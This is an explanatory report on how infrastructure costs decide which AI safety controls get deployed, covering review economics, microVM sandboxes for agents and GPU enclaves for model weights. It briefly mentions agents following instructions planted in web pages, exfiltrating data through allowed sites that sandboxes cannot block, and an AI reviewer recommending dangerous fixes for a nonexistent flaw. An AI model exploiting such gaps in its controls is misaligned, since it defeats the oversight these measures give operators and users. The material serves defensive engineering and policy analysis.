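# How infrastructure costs decide which AI safety controls get deployed

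## What does a safety control cost, and when does a developer pay for it?

An AI safety control is a technical or procedural measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous answers, a sealed-off machine for running code that a model has written, and a rule that a person must approve a payment before software sends it. Some controls have become defaults, the settings a user gets without choosing anything. Others have stayed optional or never gone beyond the research papers that proposed them, often because they needed too much computing or made a product too slow or irritating to use. A few of these became standard later, when a new technology greatly reduced those drawbacks.

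Many of a safety control's costs arise when a model runs. A language model is a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, and the software that applies them to text. Training happens once, and its cost spreads over every later use, but each use requires more computing. The model reads text as tokens, which are fragments a little shorter than the average English word, and writes its answer one token at a time. Companies that sell access charge by the million tokens, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, gives $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for Claude Opus 5, a large Anthropic model from July 2026. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, cost $1 and $6 when OpenAI announced it in June 2026, and $0.20 and $1.20 after a price cut five weeks later.

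An AI agent is a model working in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit. Ordinary software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. A single task can take hundreds of rounds, so agents use far more tokens than chatbots. Agents can also do harm more directly, because a bad command takes effect at once, without a reader having to act on it as they would on a chatbot's bad advice.

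### Six kinds of cost

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Engineers usually give it as overhead, the extra computing as a percentage of the cost of running without the control. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who worked on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, suggests in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that lost quality can go into the same unit. Suppose a safer model does slightly worse at some job, and a user can win back the difference by having it answer twice and keeping the better answer. The user now pays for two answers instead of one, an overhead of 100%. If one job in ten needs four answers and the rest need one, the overhead is 30%. (Leike writes 40%, which counts the answer the user would have paid for anyway.)

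Some lost capability has no such remedy, because the product refuses to do things that customers legitimately want. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with conservative restrictions. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer and found more users, though Leike grants that the products also differed in other ways. A safety measure can also make the product better, in which case it needs no further argument. People who compared answers preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the smaller model had learned to follow instructions.

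A safety control can make a user wait for an answer while a check runs, or delay a model's release until the safety work is done. By Leike's account, the training steps that made GPT-3 follow instructions took OpenAI about nine months the first time and about three months once the team could reuse its code and data.

Controls also produce false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a control wrongly blocks or flags. Since nearly all cases are harmless, even a low rate causes many interruptions, and people have to spend time and attention sorting them out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, notes on a page now hosted by the Alignment Forum that requiring people to approve a system's major actions limits how fast the whole system can go. OpenAI has remarked that impractical defences go unused. Waiting, false alarms and approval queues usually make a defence impractical.

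The remaining cost is engineering work, which can be very expensive. Yudkowsky's page mentions NASA software that was almost free of bugs but cost 100 times as much per line as usual. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT is much lower, at 5 to 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Most of InstructGPT's cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller.

A control's cost curve, meaning how the cost of one unit changes over time or with the amount in use, depends heavily on whether the control consumes engineering, computing or reviewers' time. Engineering is largely a one-off expense, so its share of the cost of each task shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The need for computing grows with use, but computing gets cheaper over the years. The need for reviewers' time also grows with use, and an hour of it doesn't get cheaper.

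### The deployment threshold

A company that treats a control as an investment will adopt it when

p × L × s > C

p is the chance that a task ends in a harmful incident, and L is the loss that the company itself would bear from one. s is the share of incidents that the control averts, which equals one minus its miss rate (the share of harmful cases it lets through). C is the sum of all the costs above, per task. The left-hand side is the deployment threshold, the cost below which a control is worth more to the party paying for it than it costs.

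Suppose a company runs an AI agent for its customers, and one task in 100,000 ends in an incident that costs the company $50,000. The expected loss is 50 cents a task, so a control that stops 80% of incidents is worth 40 cents a task. If a person can review each task for $2 and a small model can do it for 4 cents, and both stop 80% of incidents, the company would buy only the model's review, because the person's costs more than it saves.

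Four cents is a realistic cost for a review. At the reduced price Woolf lists, it covers GPT-5.6 Luna reading about 150,000 tokens and writing about 8,000. At Luna's launch price, the same review would have cost 20 cents. With Claude Opus 5 it would cost 95 cents, which is over the threshold, so a deployer would have no business case for using the stronger model to review every task.

Now suppose each incident also costs people outside the company $5 million, for example because the agent leaks the records of people who never dealt with the deployer. Economists call such losses externalities. Preventing them makes the control worth another $40 a task, but the deployer receives none of that.

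| Review of one task (invented example) | Cost | Pays for the deployer (threshold $0.40) | Pays once outsiders count (threshold $40.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | $0.04 | yes | yes |
| Large model | $0.95 | no | yes |
| Person | $2.00 | no | yes |

Any control that costs between 40 cents and $40.40 is worth having, but the deployer has no reason of its own to buy it. To give the deployer a reason, either the cost has to drop below 40 cents or something such as a law, a lawsuit, an insurer or a large customer's contract has to make the deployer bear the outsiders' losses.

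False alarms can also make the cheap option too expensive. If the small model wrongly stops 2% of harmless tasks, and each mistake costs $20 in staff time and lost goodwill, false alarms add 40 cents a task to the 4 cents spent on computing. At a total of 44 cents a task, the deployer drops the control. Over 100,000 tasks, it would have raised about 2,000 false alarms and might still have missed the single incident it was meant to stop.

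A cheap, decent control can also weaken the deployer's reason to pay for a more thorough one, even where society would gain from having both. With the small model's review working, the deployer's remaining expected loss is 10 cents a task. Adding a person who catches 80% of what the model misses would be worth 8 cents to the deployer and $8 to everyone else, but would still cost $2.

### Barges and data breaches

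An earlier version of this inequality appears in Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an American negligence case. In January 1944 a tug's crew cast off a line between two rows of barges in New York Harbor, and six barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke away, and nobody noticed the leak.

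The court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving the barge unattended. Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the severity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is liable if B < PL. A storm or a crowded harbour raises P. The burden matters too, because the attendant must sometimes go ashore and "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". Hand held that in a busy wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, so the owner had to bear part of the loss. The disputed precaution, a person keeping watch, is also the most expensive item in the table above.

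Hand's formula is a test for courts that assign fault, and it doesn't describe how barge owners behave. It has no term for partial protection. Its L also includes injury to others, while the L in the deployment threshold includes only the payer's own loss. Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that the test Hand applied differs somewhat from the one that modern writers on law and economics credit to him. On either reading, liability links the two kinds of L, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it does to others has a larger loss of its own to avoid. In the invented example, full liability would raise the deployer's loss per incident from $50,000 to $5.05 million, and the deployer would buy the human review if nothing cheaper existed.

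Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out the firm's side of the problem. Their firm holds some data. Without further protection an attack succeeds with probability v, and L here stands for the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage a successful one would do, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z dollars on security lowers the probability of success to S(z, v), with each dollar achieving less than the one before. The firm picks the z that maximises

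[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

and so it stops where the last dollar averts exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Their best-known result is that, for two broad classes of S, the firm should never spend more than 37% of the expected loss, and usually much less. This limit follows from diminishing returns. In one of the two classes, spending reduces the remaining risk at a constant proportional rate a, so that S = v × e^(−az). The best z is then ln(avL)/a. Write x for avL, and the spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(x)/x, which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%. The 40-cent threshold in the example above can be higher, at 80% of the expected loss, because the deployer must either review a task or not, while Gordon and Loeb's firm can buy security by the dollar and stops when another dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

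Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable data may not be worth any spending, because protecting it costs too much for what it achieves, and that a firm can do better by concentrating on moderately vulnerable data. This is sound advice for a firm with a customer list, but it is uncomfortable when a breach would mostly hurt other people, because the model counts only the firm's own monetary loss. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend the model for public assets or catastrophic losses, which rules out much of what worries people about advanced AI.

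### The alignment tax

AI researchers call the cost side of the inequality the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of making sure an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it tries to do what people want) compared with building an unaligned one. This includes developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, and notes that he credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Yudkowsky's Alignment Forum page had put an earlier version in terms of time, saying that a careful project would need at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that took every shortcut. Strictly, the phrase concerns the model's own behaviour. Locking down the machine that runs the model imposes the same sorts of cost without aligning anything, so the looser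 term "safety tax" suits it better.

Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: companies and governments can be willing to pay it, or researchers can reduce it. In the terms used above, the first means acting on a larger L, and the second means lowering C.

Leike doubts that willingness to pay for safety achieves much in a competitive market without standards that bind every developer. Customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers, so even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. The tax matters much less where developers are not competing for customers. If a company uses AI systems for alignment research that would cost 1% of a new model's budget, a 1,000% tax raises that cost to only 11% of the budget. A developer may therefore be able to afford a control for internal use that it could not afford in a public product.

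### How a cost falls

Engineers have found several ways to make C smaller, and most real cases combine two or three of them.

- Specialised design: they strip a general-purpose tool down to the few functions the control needs.
- Hardware support: a chip does in its circuits what software used to do slowly.
- Reuse of work already done: on the price lists that Woolf quotes, having a model go back over text that it has already processed and stored costs a tenth as much as fresh text, 2 cents per million tokens instead of 20 for Luna.
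- Checking only suspicious cases: in the invented example, a person who looks only at the 2% of tasks that the model flags costs 4 cents a task instead of $2. If that person clears the false alarms before any customer notices, the total is 8 cents and the deployer wants the control again.
- Replacing human labour: a model does the reviewer's job, at whatever a model costs that year.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, measured the cost of reaching a given score with an AI model on five benchmarks (standard tests) in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A shorter version, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), estimates that this is six times as fast as the fall in the price of computing.

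In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a slower fall in prices, of 5- to 10-fold a year, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. They attribute about threefold of it to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and more competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) traces the savings to smaller models that match older large ones, more efficient software for running them, better chips, and models that reach answers in fewer tokens. On one hard mathematics test, a model in December 2025 needed about 5 million tokens to reach a score that had taken 43 million in April.

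The disagreement makes little difference in this example. The price of the 95-cent review by a large model would fall below the 40-cent threshold in about four months at Roodman's rate, and in six or seven months at the slowest rate in Gundlach and colleagues' range.

The cost of real controls may fall more slowly than that. On a test of graduate-level science, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold, so a simple filter built on a weak model may already have had most of its savings. The price of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so a control that must keep pace with the strongest systems faces rising costs. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be more brittle and to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere. These flaws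 matter more in a safety control than in most products, because some people will be trying to fool it.

The prices companies actually pay have fallen more slowly than the benchmark figures. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp showing that the effective price firms pay per token fell 41% between March and early September 2026. At that rate, the price would fall roughly threefold in a year. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices moved in the opposite direction during 2026 from the price of renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. A control billed by the token can therefore get cheaper in the same months that one billed by the GPU-hour gets more expensive.

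## How did giving each AI agent its own virtual machine become affordable?

An AI agent's commands run on a real computer. A coding agent installs packages, changes settings and runs programs it wrote seconds earlier, usually before anyone has read them. The model may have made a mistake, or followed an instruction that somebody planted in a web page it read. Docker, which makes tools for packaging and running software, warns in its post *Why MicroVMs* (2026) that a single command on an unprotected laptop can delete the user's files, leak stored passwords or contact a machine it shouldn't.

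Security engineers therefore treat an agent's code as untrusted, much as they would a stranger's program. They do this even when the agent is good at its job, because no one has checked the code thoroughly. In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a developer recounts using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a blog with 146 posts and 6,024 images to new software. The blog improved, but the developer no longer fully understood its code. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, also warns that on a server, code running in the same place as the agent can reach the agent's credentials and memory.

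The usual protection is a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code running in it can read, change or contact. Sandboxes range from a few rules about files to a complete virtual machine, and they differ mainly in how much the code inside shares with the rest of the computer.

### What containers and virtual machines share

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory, files and network connections, which programs use through requests called system calls. A container is an isolated group of processes that shares its kernel with other containers on the machine. *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) describes the two Linux features that make this work: namespaces keep each container's view of the system separate, and cgroups cap the resources it can use. A container starts quickly because the kernel is already running.

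The shared kernel is also the weak point, because a flaw in it can expose every container on the machine. An operator can reduce the risk by blocking system calls, but a program that needs a blocked call stops working. Ordinary software may need hundreds of system calls, and allowing them leaves more of the kernel open to attack.

Each virtual machine runs its own kernel on imitation hardware. On Linux, KVM, a part of the host computer's kernel, uses the processor's built-in features to keep virtual machines apart. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, sets up each one and imitates its disk, network card and other devices. Code that takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine has still not reached the host computer. Brooker (2025) writes in *Seven Years of Firecracker* that the operator no longer has to choose between features and security, because the virtual machine's kernel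 can offer every system call without exposing the host's kernel.

Sharing a kernel also affects speed. In one experiment, *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a program for 80 minutes and started a memory-intensive program alongside it every ten minutes. In ordinary containers, the original program slowed down as more were added, because they all competed for the same locks inside the kernel. In a small virtual machine, it was slower just after starting, while it claimed its memory, but after that the other programs didn't affect its speed.

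### Lambda before 2018

The technology that made virtual machines cheap enough for agents came from AWS Lambda, which AWS launched in 2014. Customers upload small programs called functions, AWS runs them on demand, and customers pay only for what they use. This is called "serverless" computing because customers never deal with the servers.

At first Lambda used containers to separate each customer's functions from one another and full virtual machines to separate customers. This was safe but wasteful, because other customers couldn't use the spare capacity in one customer's virtual machine. *Firecracker* (2018), AWS's announcement of the replacement, explains that the company accepted some inefficiency at launch because it didn't know how popular the service would be. Four years after launch, Lambda was handling trillions of executions a month for hundreds of thousands of customers, and AWS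 revisited its efficiency.

Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) gives a second motive: customers wanted faster scaling and shorter delays, which AWS couldn't deliver with traditional virtual machines. Neither account mentions AI. AWS readily funded the invention for its cloud business, since a tiny saving on each execution adds up over trillions of them. It also had its own reasons to insist on strong isolation. If one AWS customer's code had read another's data, AWS would have borne much of the harm through lost business.

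### What Firecracker left out

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor that creates microVMs, which are stripped-down virtual machines that each have their own kernel, start fast and use little memory. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team built it for AWS. They wanted to run thousands of functions on one server, at close to the speed of an unprotected program, and to support any Linux software without changes. The last requirement ruled out several lighter designs that work only with particular programming languages or specially rebuilt programs.

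Firecracker's engineers kept KVM and replaced QEMU, the monitor commonly used with it. QEMU can imitate more than 40 devices, including sound cards, video cards and USB ports, and has over 1.4 million lines of code. The *Firecracker* paper reports that the replacement, Firecracker, has about 50,000 lines, 96% fewer. It imitates only a disk, a network card, a serial port and enough of a keyboard controller to reset the machine. It has no BIOS (the program that starts an ordinary PC), cannot move a running machine to another server, and could not start Windows without significant changes, but Lambda functions need none of these features. The engineers began with crosvm, Google's monitor for Chrome OS, and deleted more than half of its code.

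A smaller monitor is cheaper to run and gives an attacker less code to exploit, although the 96% figure slightly overstates the reduction because both monitors also depend on KVM's 120,000 lines. Including KVM, the total fell by 89%, from about 1.52 million lines to 170,000. Firecracker also relies on the server's Linux kernel for scheduling, memory management and disk access. AWS runs each Firecracker process inside its own restrictive sandbox as a second barrier. Agache and colleagues listed formal proofs of correctness as an opportunity for future work.

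A Firecracker microVM starts running the customer's code in less than 125 milliseconds, and one server can create up to 150 microVMs a second. The memory overhead is about 3 MB per machine, compared with 13 MB for Cloud Hypervisor, a similar slimmed-down virtual machine monitor from Intel, and 131 MB for QEMU. The smallest Lambda functions have 128 MB, so QEMU's overhead would have more than doubled the memory each one needed. The table shows how many machines fit on a server with 1 TB of memory.

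| Monitor | Overhead per machine | Functions of 128 MB | Agents of 2 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overhead at all | 0 MB | 8,192 | 512 |
| Firecracker | 3 MB | 8,004 | 511 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 13 MB | 7,436 | 508 |
| QEMU | 131 MB | 4,048 | 481 |

Firecracker therefore fits nearly twice as many small functions on a server as QEMU does. The real gain was probably larger, because most functions use much less than their allowance. This lets AWS promise customers more memory and processor time than its servers contain, and the *Firecracker* paper reports ratios of up to ten in production. At a ratio of ten, a function with a 128 MB allowance would occupy about 13 MB on average, and QEMU's overhead would be ten times that.

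### Agents spend much of their time waiting

A coding agent needs far more memory than a small function. For an agent that uses 2 GB, Firecracker's memory overhead is 0.15% and QEMU's is 6%. Few companies would give up strong isolation to save 6% of their memory, so start-up and idle time matter more than memory overhead.

Start-up time matters because developers can choose not to use a slow sandbox. Docker treats any delay before an agent starts working as a reason for people to run it unprotected. Firecracker's 125 milliseconds covers only starting the machine itself, and the agent's programming tools and libraries must also load. To avoid loading them each time, AWS uses snapshots. It starts a machine once, loads all the software, and saves the memory contents and the processor and device state to a file. Each new machine starts from a copy of that file.

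Brooker, an AWS engineer, describes how one of the company's databases uses snapshots. Restoring a snapshot is orders of magnitude faster than a fresh start, which would take a couple of hundred milliseconds. Copies restored from the same snapshot can also share any memory that none of them has changed, which saves a lot of space. However, cryptography depends on random numbers, and identical copies may generate the same ones, so the engineers have to make the copies different again.

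Start-up time and memory use are still falling. *Nanvix* (2026), a research design that replaces Linux inside the virtual machine with a much smaller system, starts about 100 times faster than Linux does in Firecracker. A program running on it also needs 30 to 50% less memory than the same program restored from a snapshot. An agent that works for ten minutes would gain little from the faster start, but a service that opens a new sandbox for every command might gain a lot.

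Idle time is expensive because a waiting machine still occupies memory. *Firecracker* estimates that memory makes up roughly 40% of the capital cost of a typical server, and therefore that an idle function should cost 40% as much as a busy one. Lambda functions are usually short, but an agent's session can last hours, and the agent may spend much of that time waiting for a model's answer or for its user to return. Suspending the machine avoids most of this cost. The service writes the machine's memory to disk, frees the hardware, and reloads the memory when someone needs the machine again.

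### What a microVM costs in 2026

AWS first sold microVMs specifically for agents through Bedrock AgentCore, which it previewed in July 2025. AgentCore gives each session its own microVM for up to eight hours and then destroys it. In June 2026, AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs, which customers can rent directly to run code from users or AI models. They were available in five regions at launch and ten by August (AWS, 2026).

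AWS charges $0.0000276944 a second for each virtual processor and $0.0000036667 a second for each gigabyte of memory. The standard configuration, with one processor and 2 GB, costs 12.6 cents an hour, about what Anthropic charges for 5,000 tokens written by Claude Opus 5. A ten-minute task would cost 2.4 cents, including the start from a snapshot. The hypothetical company in the previous section could spend up to 40 cents a task on a control that stopped 80% of incidents, so a microVM that stopped that many would save the company many times what it cost. The company would spend part of the 2.4 cents even without the control, because the code has to run somewhere.

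In AWS's own example, suspending idle machines roughly halves the bill. A company has 100 developers, each of whom uses a sandbox for two and a half hours of an eight-hour day, and it pays $12.41 per developer per month. At the same prices, leaving the machines on for all eight hours would cost about $25. Saving and reloading 2 GB costs about 1.1 cents, as much as leaving the machine on for five minutes, so suspension makes sense when a person goes to a meeting, but seldom when the agent is waiting for a model to reply. In a demonstration, AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* sets the machine to suspend after 15 minutes without activity. AWS counts suspended time towards the eight-hour limit, so a sandbox cannot stay suspended overnight.

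Some customers consider the service expensive. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* (2026) quotes a Reddit user who calculated a price of $3.03 a day, more than nine times the spot price of Fargate, AWS's service for running containers. InfoQ attributes the premium to virtual-machine isolation and suspension. Isolation can't explain much of it, because Fargate also uses Firecracker. Part of the gap exists because spot prices are discounted rates for spare capacity. Adeboye's *AWS Lambda MicroVMs pricing vs Northflank* (2026) lists Northflank rates at which one processor and 2 GB of memory would cost 3.3 cents an hour, about a quarter of AWS's price. Adeboye works for Northflank, which competes with AWS, and the article overstates AWS's snapshot charges. But Northflank's sandboxes also use microVMs, so most of AWS's premium probably pays for convenience.

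### Who uses microVMs by default

Many coding agents run on developers' laptops, where Firecracker is little help because it needs Linux and most laptops run Windows or macOS. Docker therefore wrote a new virtual machine monitor that uses the virtualization features of all three systems. In January, Docker (2026) released a version of Docker Sandboxes for macOS and Windows that runs each session in its own microVM. By April, it was promoting this version for Linux as well.

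Ordinary containers, Docker's original business, suit coding agents poorly because the agents often need to build and run containers themselves, and doing this inside a container requires special privileges that weaken the isolation. Docker's product gives the agent its own complete container system inside the microVM. The company says there is now no trade-off between safety and speed, but its post includes no start-up times or memory figures to support this.

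Demand for AI agents funded this engineering, though safety was only part of the appeal. Docker tells developers they can leave an agent to work unsupervised, so the product makes the agent more useful as well as safer. A control that lets customers do more is much easier to sell than one that only prevents accidents.

Even so, developers have to install Docker Sandboxes separately, while the coding agent may come with a lighter sandbox that restricts an ordinary process on the user's own computer. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's staff use its coding agent. Administrators require a sandbox that either makes files read-only or lets the agent write in approved folders, and they control which websites it can reach. The post doesn't mention a virtual machine. An operating system can enforce limits like these with almost no overhead, but the isolation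 of the agent's code still depends on the computer's own kernel.

Cloud companies use different kinds of sandbox for AI agents. InfoQ reports that Microsoft's Azure uses microVMs, while Cloudflare uses containers. Google offers gVisor, which intercepts a program's system calls and handles many of them outside the main kernel. All these companies could use virtual machines, so their choice now depends on other things, such as how well a sandbox fits with the rest of their software and how close it is to users.

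### What is still expensive

Disk access was Firecracker's main weakness in 2020. It handled about 13,000 operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. Agache and colleagues expected large improvements but did not think the hardware of the time would let them close the gap completely. Slow disk access matters more for coding agents than for most Lambda functions, because agents install packages and compile programs, which involves reading and writing thousands of small files.

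Leaving out devices also meant leaving out GPUs. Most agents don't need a GPU in the sandbox, because the model runs elsewhere and only its commands run in the sandbox. Agents that train models or process video do need one, and Lambda MicroVMs don't offer them. Northflank rents sandboxes with GPUs, so only some virtual machine products have this limit.

Running the machines also takes work. Yan Cui, a consultant on serverless computing, notes that Lambda MicroVMs leave the customer to decide when to start each machine, who it belongs to and when to delete it. One default network setting also stops containers inside the machine from looking up internet addresses. Agache and colleagues concluded that "Compatibility is Hard" after AWS engineers turned off hyperthreading, a processor feature that lets one core do two jobs at once, and unexpectedly uncovered two bugs in a widely used library and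 one in their own code.

A cheaper microVM does not reduce the work of deciding which files an agent can see, which websites it can contact and which passwords it can use. OpenAI's settings for Codex include lists of allowed and blocked websites, rules for particular commands, and approval for actions that leave the sandbox. Its security staff also study the logs to see how often the network limits get in the way and where they need adjusting.

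Permissions also determine how much harm the sandbox can prevent. An agent has to change the project it is working on, so the sandbox cannot protect that project from bad changes. In a summary of Docker's May 2026 post, daily.dev notes that an agent with access to a site such as GitHub could also send private data there, because a filter that works by website can't separate proper uploads from leaks. An agent can also cause harm by giving bad advice. In October 2026, Docker described an AI code reviewer that reported a nonexistent security flaw and recommended dangerous changes to fix it. Running the reviewer in a microVM would not have stopped a person who trusted the report from making those changes.

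## What does it cost to run a model inside a hardware enclave?

A hardware enclave is a protected area of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter the code and data inside it. This is the reverse of a microVM, which protects the computer from the code running inside it. For AI, the contents worth protecting are users' prompts and the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters, usage limits or monitoring, so a theft would undo most of the developer's other safety controls.

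Companies have encrypted data on disks and networks for years. But a prompt still sits unencrypted in memory while a model processes it, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. Enclaves are meant to close this gap, an approach the industry calls confidential computing.

### Who an enclave keeps out

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, a 2025 design study written with the security company Pattern Labs, names three parties to any use of a model: the model's owner, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider whose machines run the model. The owner doesn't want the provider to copy the weights, and the user may not want either company to read the prompts. A developer that runs its own model in its own data centre is both owner and provider, so it has to worry about its own staff or an intruder who has taken over an administrator's account.

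According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, an enclave should keep out anyone with privileged access to the servers, storage, network or data centre, including support staff. It doesn't protect against software inside the enclave that is faulty or keeps its own log of prompts. It also doesn't change what the model says or does, or stop the operator from switching the machine off.

Early enclaves were unsuitable for running AI models. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that they had little memory and ran only specially written software. Confidential virtual machines, which came later, run ordinary programs in encrypted memory, and in 2023 NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its H100 chip. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, says that other ways of hiding a prompt from a cloud company either degraded the answers or ran several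 orders of magnitude slower.

### From encrypted weights to an answer

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how a developer can hand its weights to an operator it doesn't trust, and Biderman and colleagues built a prototype at Stanford that adds the user's side. Put together, the procedure goes like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives them to the operator, along with a disk image of the software that will run the model.
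2. The operator starts that image in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the machine's memory with keys that the host computer never has.
3. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement about which device and software are running. The processor reports a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The GPU signs its own report with a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip at the factory.
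4. A verification service compares these reports with a list of known-good values. If they match, a key service sends the decryption key to the virtual machine, which unlocks the weights. If someone has altered the software, the fingerprint won't match and the weights stay locked.
5. The user's device checks an attestation too, agrees on a fresh key with the virtual machine, and sends it the encrypted prompt.
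6. The processor and the GPU can't read each other's protected memory. To pass something across, the processor encrypts it and leaves it in a shared area of ordinary memory, where the GPU collects and decrypts it.
7. The GPU runs the model on unencrypted numbers in its own memory, which the hardware closes to outsiders. The answer returns by the same route.

In the Stanford prototype, attestation added two to six seconds at the start of each chat. That would annoy someone with a single quick question, but it doesn't delay later messages. Attestation for the weights normally happens once, when the machine starts, whereas the processor and the GPU exchange data many times for every token the model generates.

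### Why the arithmetic is almost free

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured computation and data transfer separately on a B300, an NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPU. Inside the enclave, large matrix multiplications, which are most of the work in a language model, ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Data transfer from the CPU to the GPU slowed from 55 gigabytes a second to 11.

Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, a model doesn't need to move much data. It does need a great many small exchanges, and each one carries a fixed delay. The processor runs a model by sending the GPU a stream of small jobs. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found on a B200 that sending one job took 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 in an enclave, because the processor has to send each command through an encrypted channel. Their rule of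 thumb is

extra time per step ≈ number of jobs × 12 microseconds

where a step produces one token for every request in progress. In a test with vLLM, a popular program for serving models, the processor sent about 185 jobs per step. The rule predicts a delay of 2.2 milliseconds, and they measured 2.28. Without the enclave a step took only 4.5 milliseconds, so the enclave cut throughput, the amount of work done per second, by a third.

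That test served eight requests at once. With more requests, each step takes longer and yields more tokens while the number of jobs stays about the same, so the delay matters less. Programmers can also reduce the delay by bundling the jobs. Asad and Grunseid wrote a simplified imitation of a model that sent 181 jobs per step, and the enclave made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the whole sequence in advance so the GPU could replay it from one command, the enclave added only 4% to the step time.

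Yin and Wang attribute more of the slowdown to small data transfers. In the run they examined most closely, 1,138 small copies to the GPU each took 44 times as long as usual, which accounted for nearly all of the slowdown. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* agrees with Asad and Grunseid, and calls job launches the larger factor in most cases. Which factor is larger probably depends on the serving software, since the two teams tested different versions with different settings. All three sources have a commercial interest in enclaves, but academic work also finds that enclaves slow communication with the GPU much more than arithmetic.

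Some of the slowdown in an enclave comes from a feature meant to save time. Serving software normally copies the results of one step back to the processor while it prepares the next. In an enclave these copies have to queue, so the software does the extra coordination without any overlap between the two tasks. Yin and Wang turned the feature off with a single setting, and throughput in the enclave rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second. An unprotected machine with the feature on reached 4,522.

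Running a model across several GPUs adds further overhead, because Blackwell chips encrypt the traffic between them. Asad and Grunseid found that this encryption reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18%, depending on how the GPUs exchanged data. It barely slows a model that is writing long answers. Training, which involves constant exchanges between GPUs, ran 10 to 13% slower on eight GPUs.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

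In 2024, enclaves appeared to slow models only slightly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested three open models on an H100, one at a time. With a single request in progress, the enclave reduced throughput by 6.9% for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 4.6% for one with 14 billion, and made no measurable difference for one with 70 billion. On the newer H200 the losses were somewhat higher, up to 8.8%.

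Larger models do more arithmetic for each token, so fixed delays matter less. But the result for the largest model makes the enclave's overhead look smaller than it would at a usable speed. Zhu and colleagues had compressed the model to fit on one H100, and it generated about 2.5 tokens a second with or without protection, less than half the speed they consider necessary for a smooth experience. At that speed each token takes about 400 milliseconds, so an added delay of a few milliseconds is hard to detect.

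A year later, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that throughput was 45 to 70% higher without the enclave, which means the enclave reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. The tests also used one H100, but three small models shared it. Only one model could be in the GPU's memory at a time, so the system gathered requests into batches and kept swapping models in and out.

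Once loaded, the models answered just as fast inside the enclave as outside it. Loading was slower, because each model swap sent 16 to 27 gigabytes of weights through the encrypted channel. Even without the enclave, the GPU spent less than half its time answering requests and most of the rest loading models. Few companies would keep swapping models on a GPU that serves a busy chatbot, but a firm with many specialised models and little traffic for each might.

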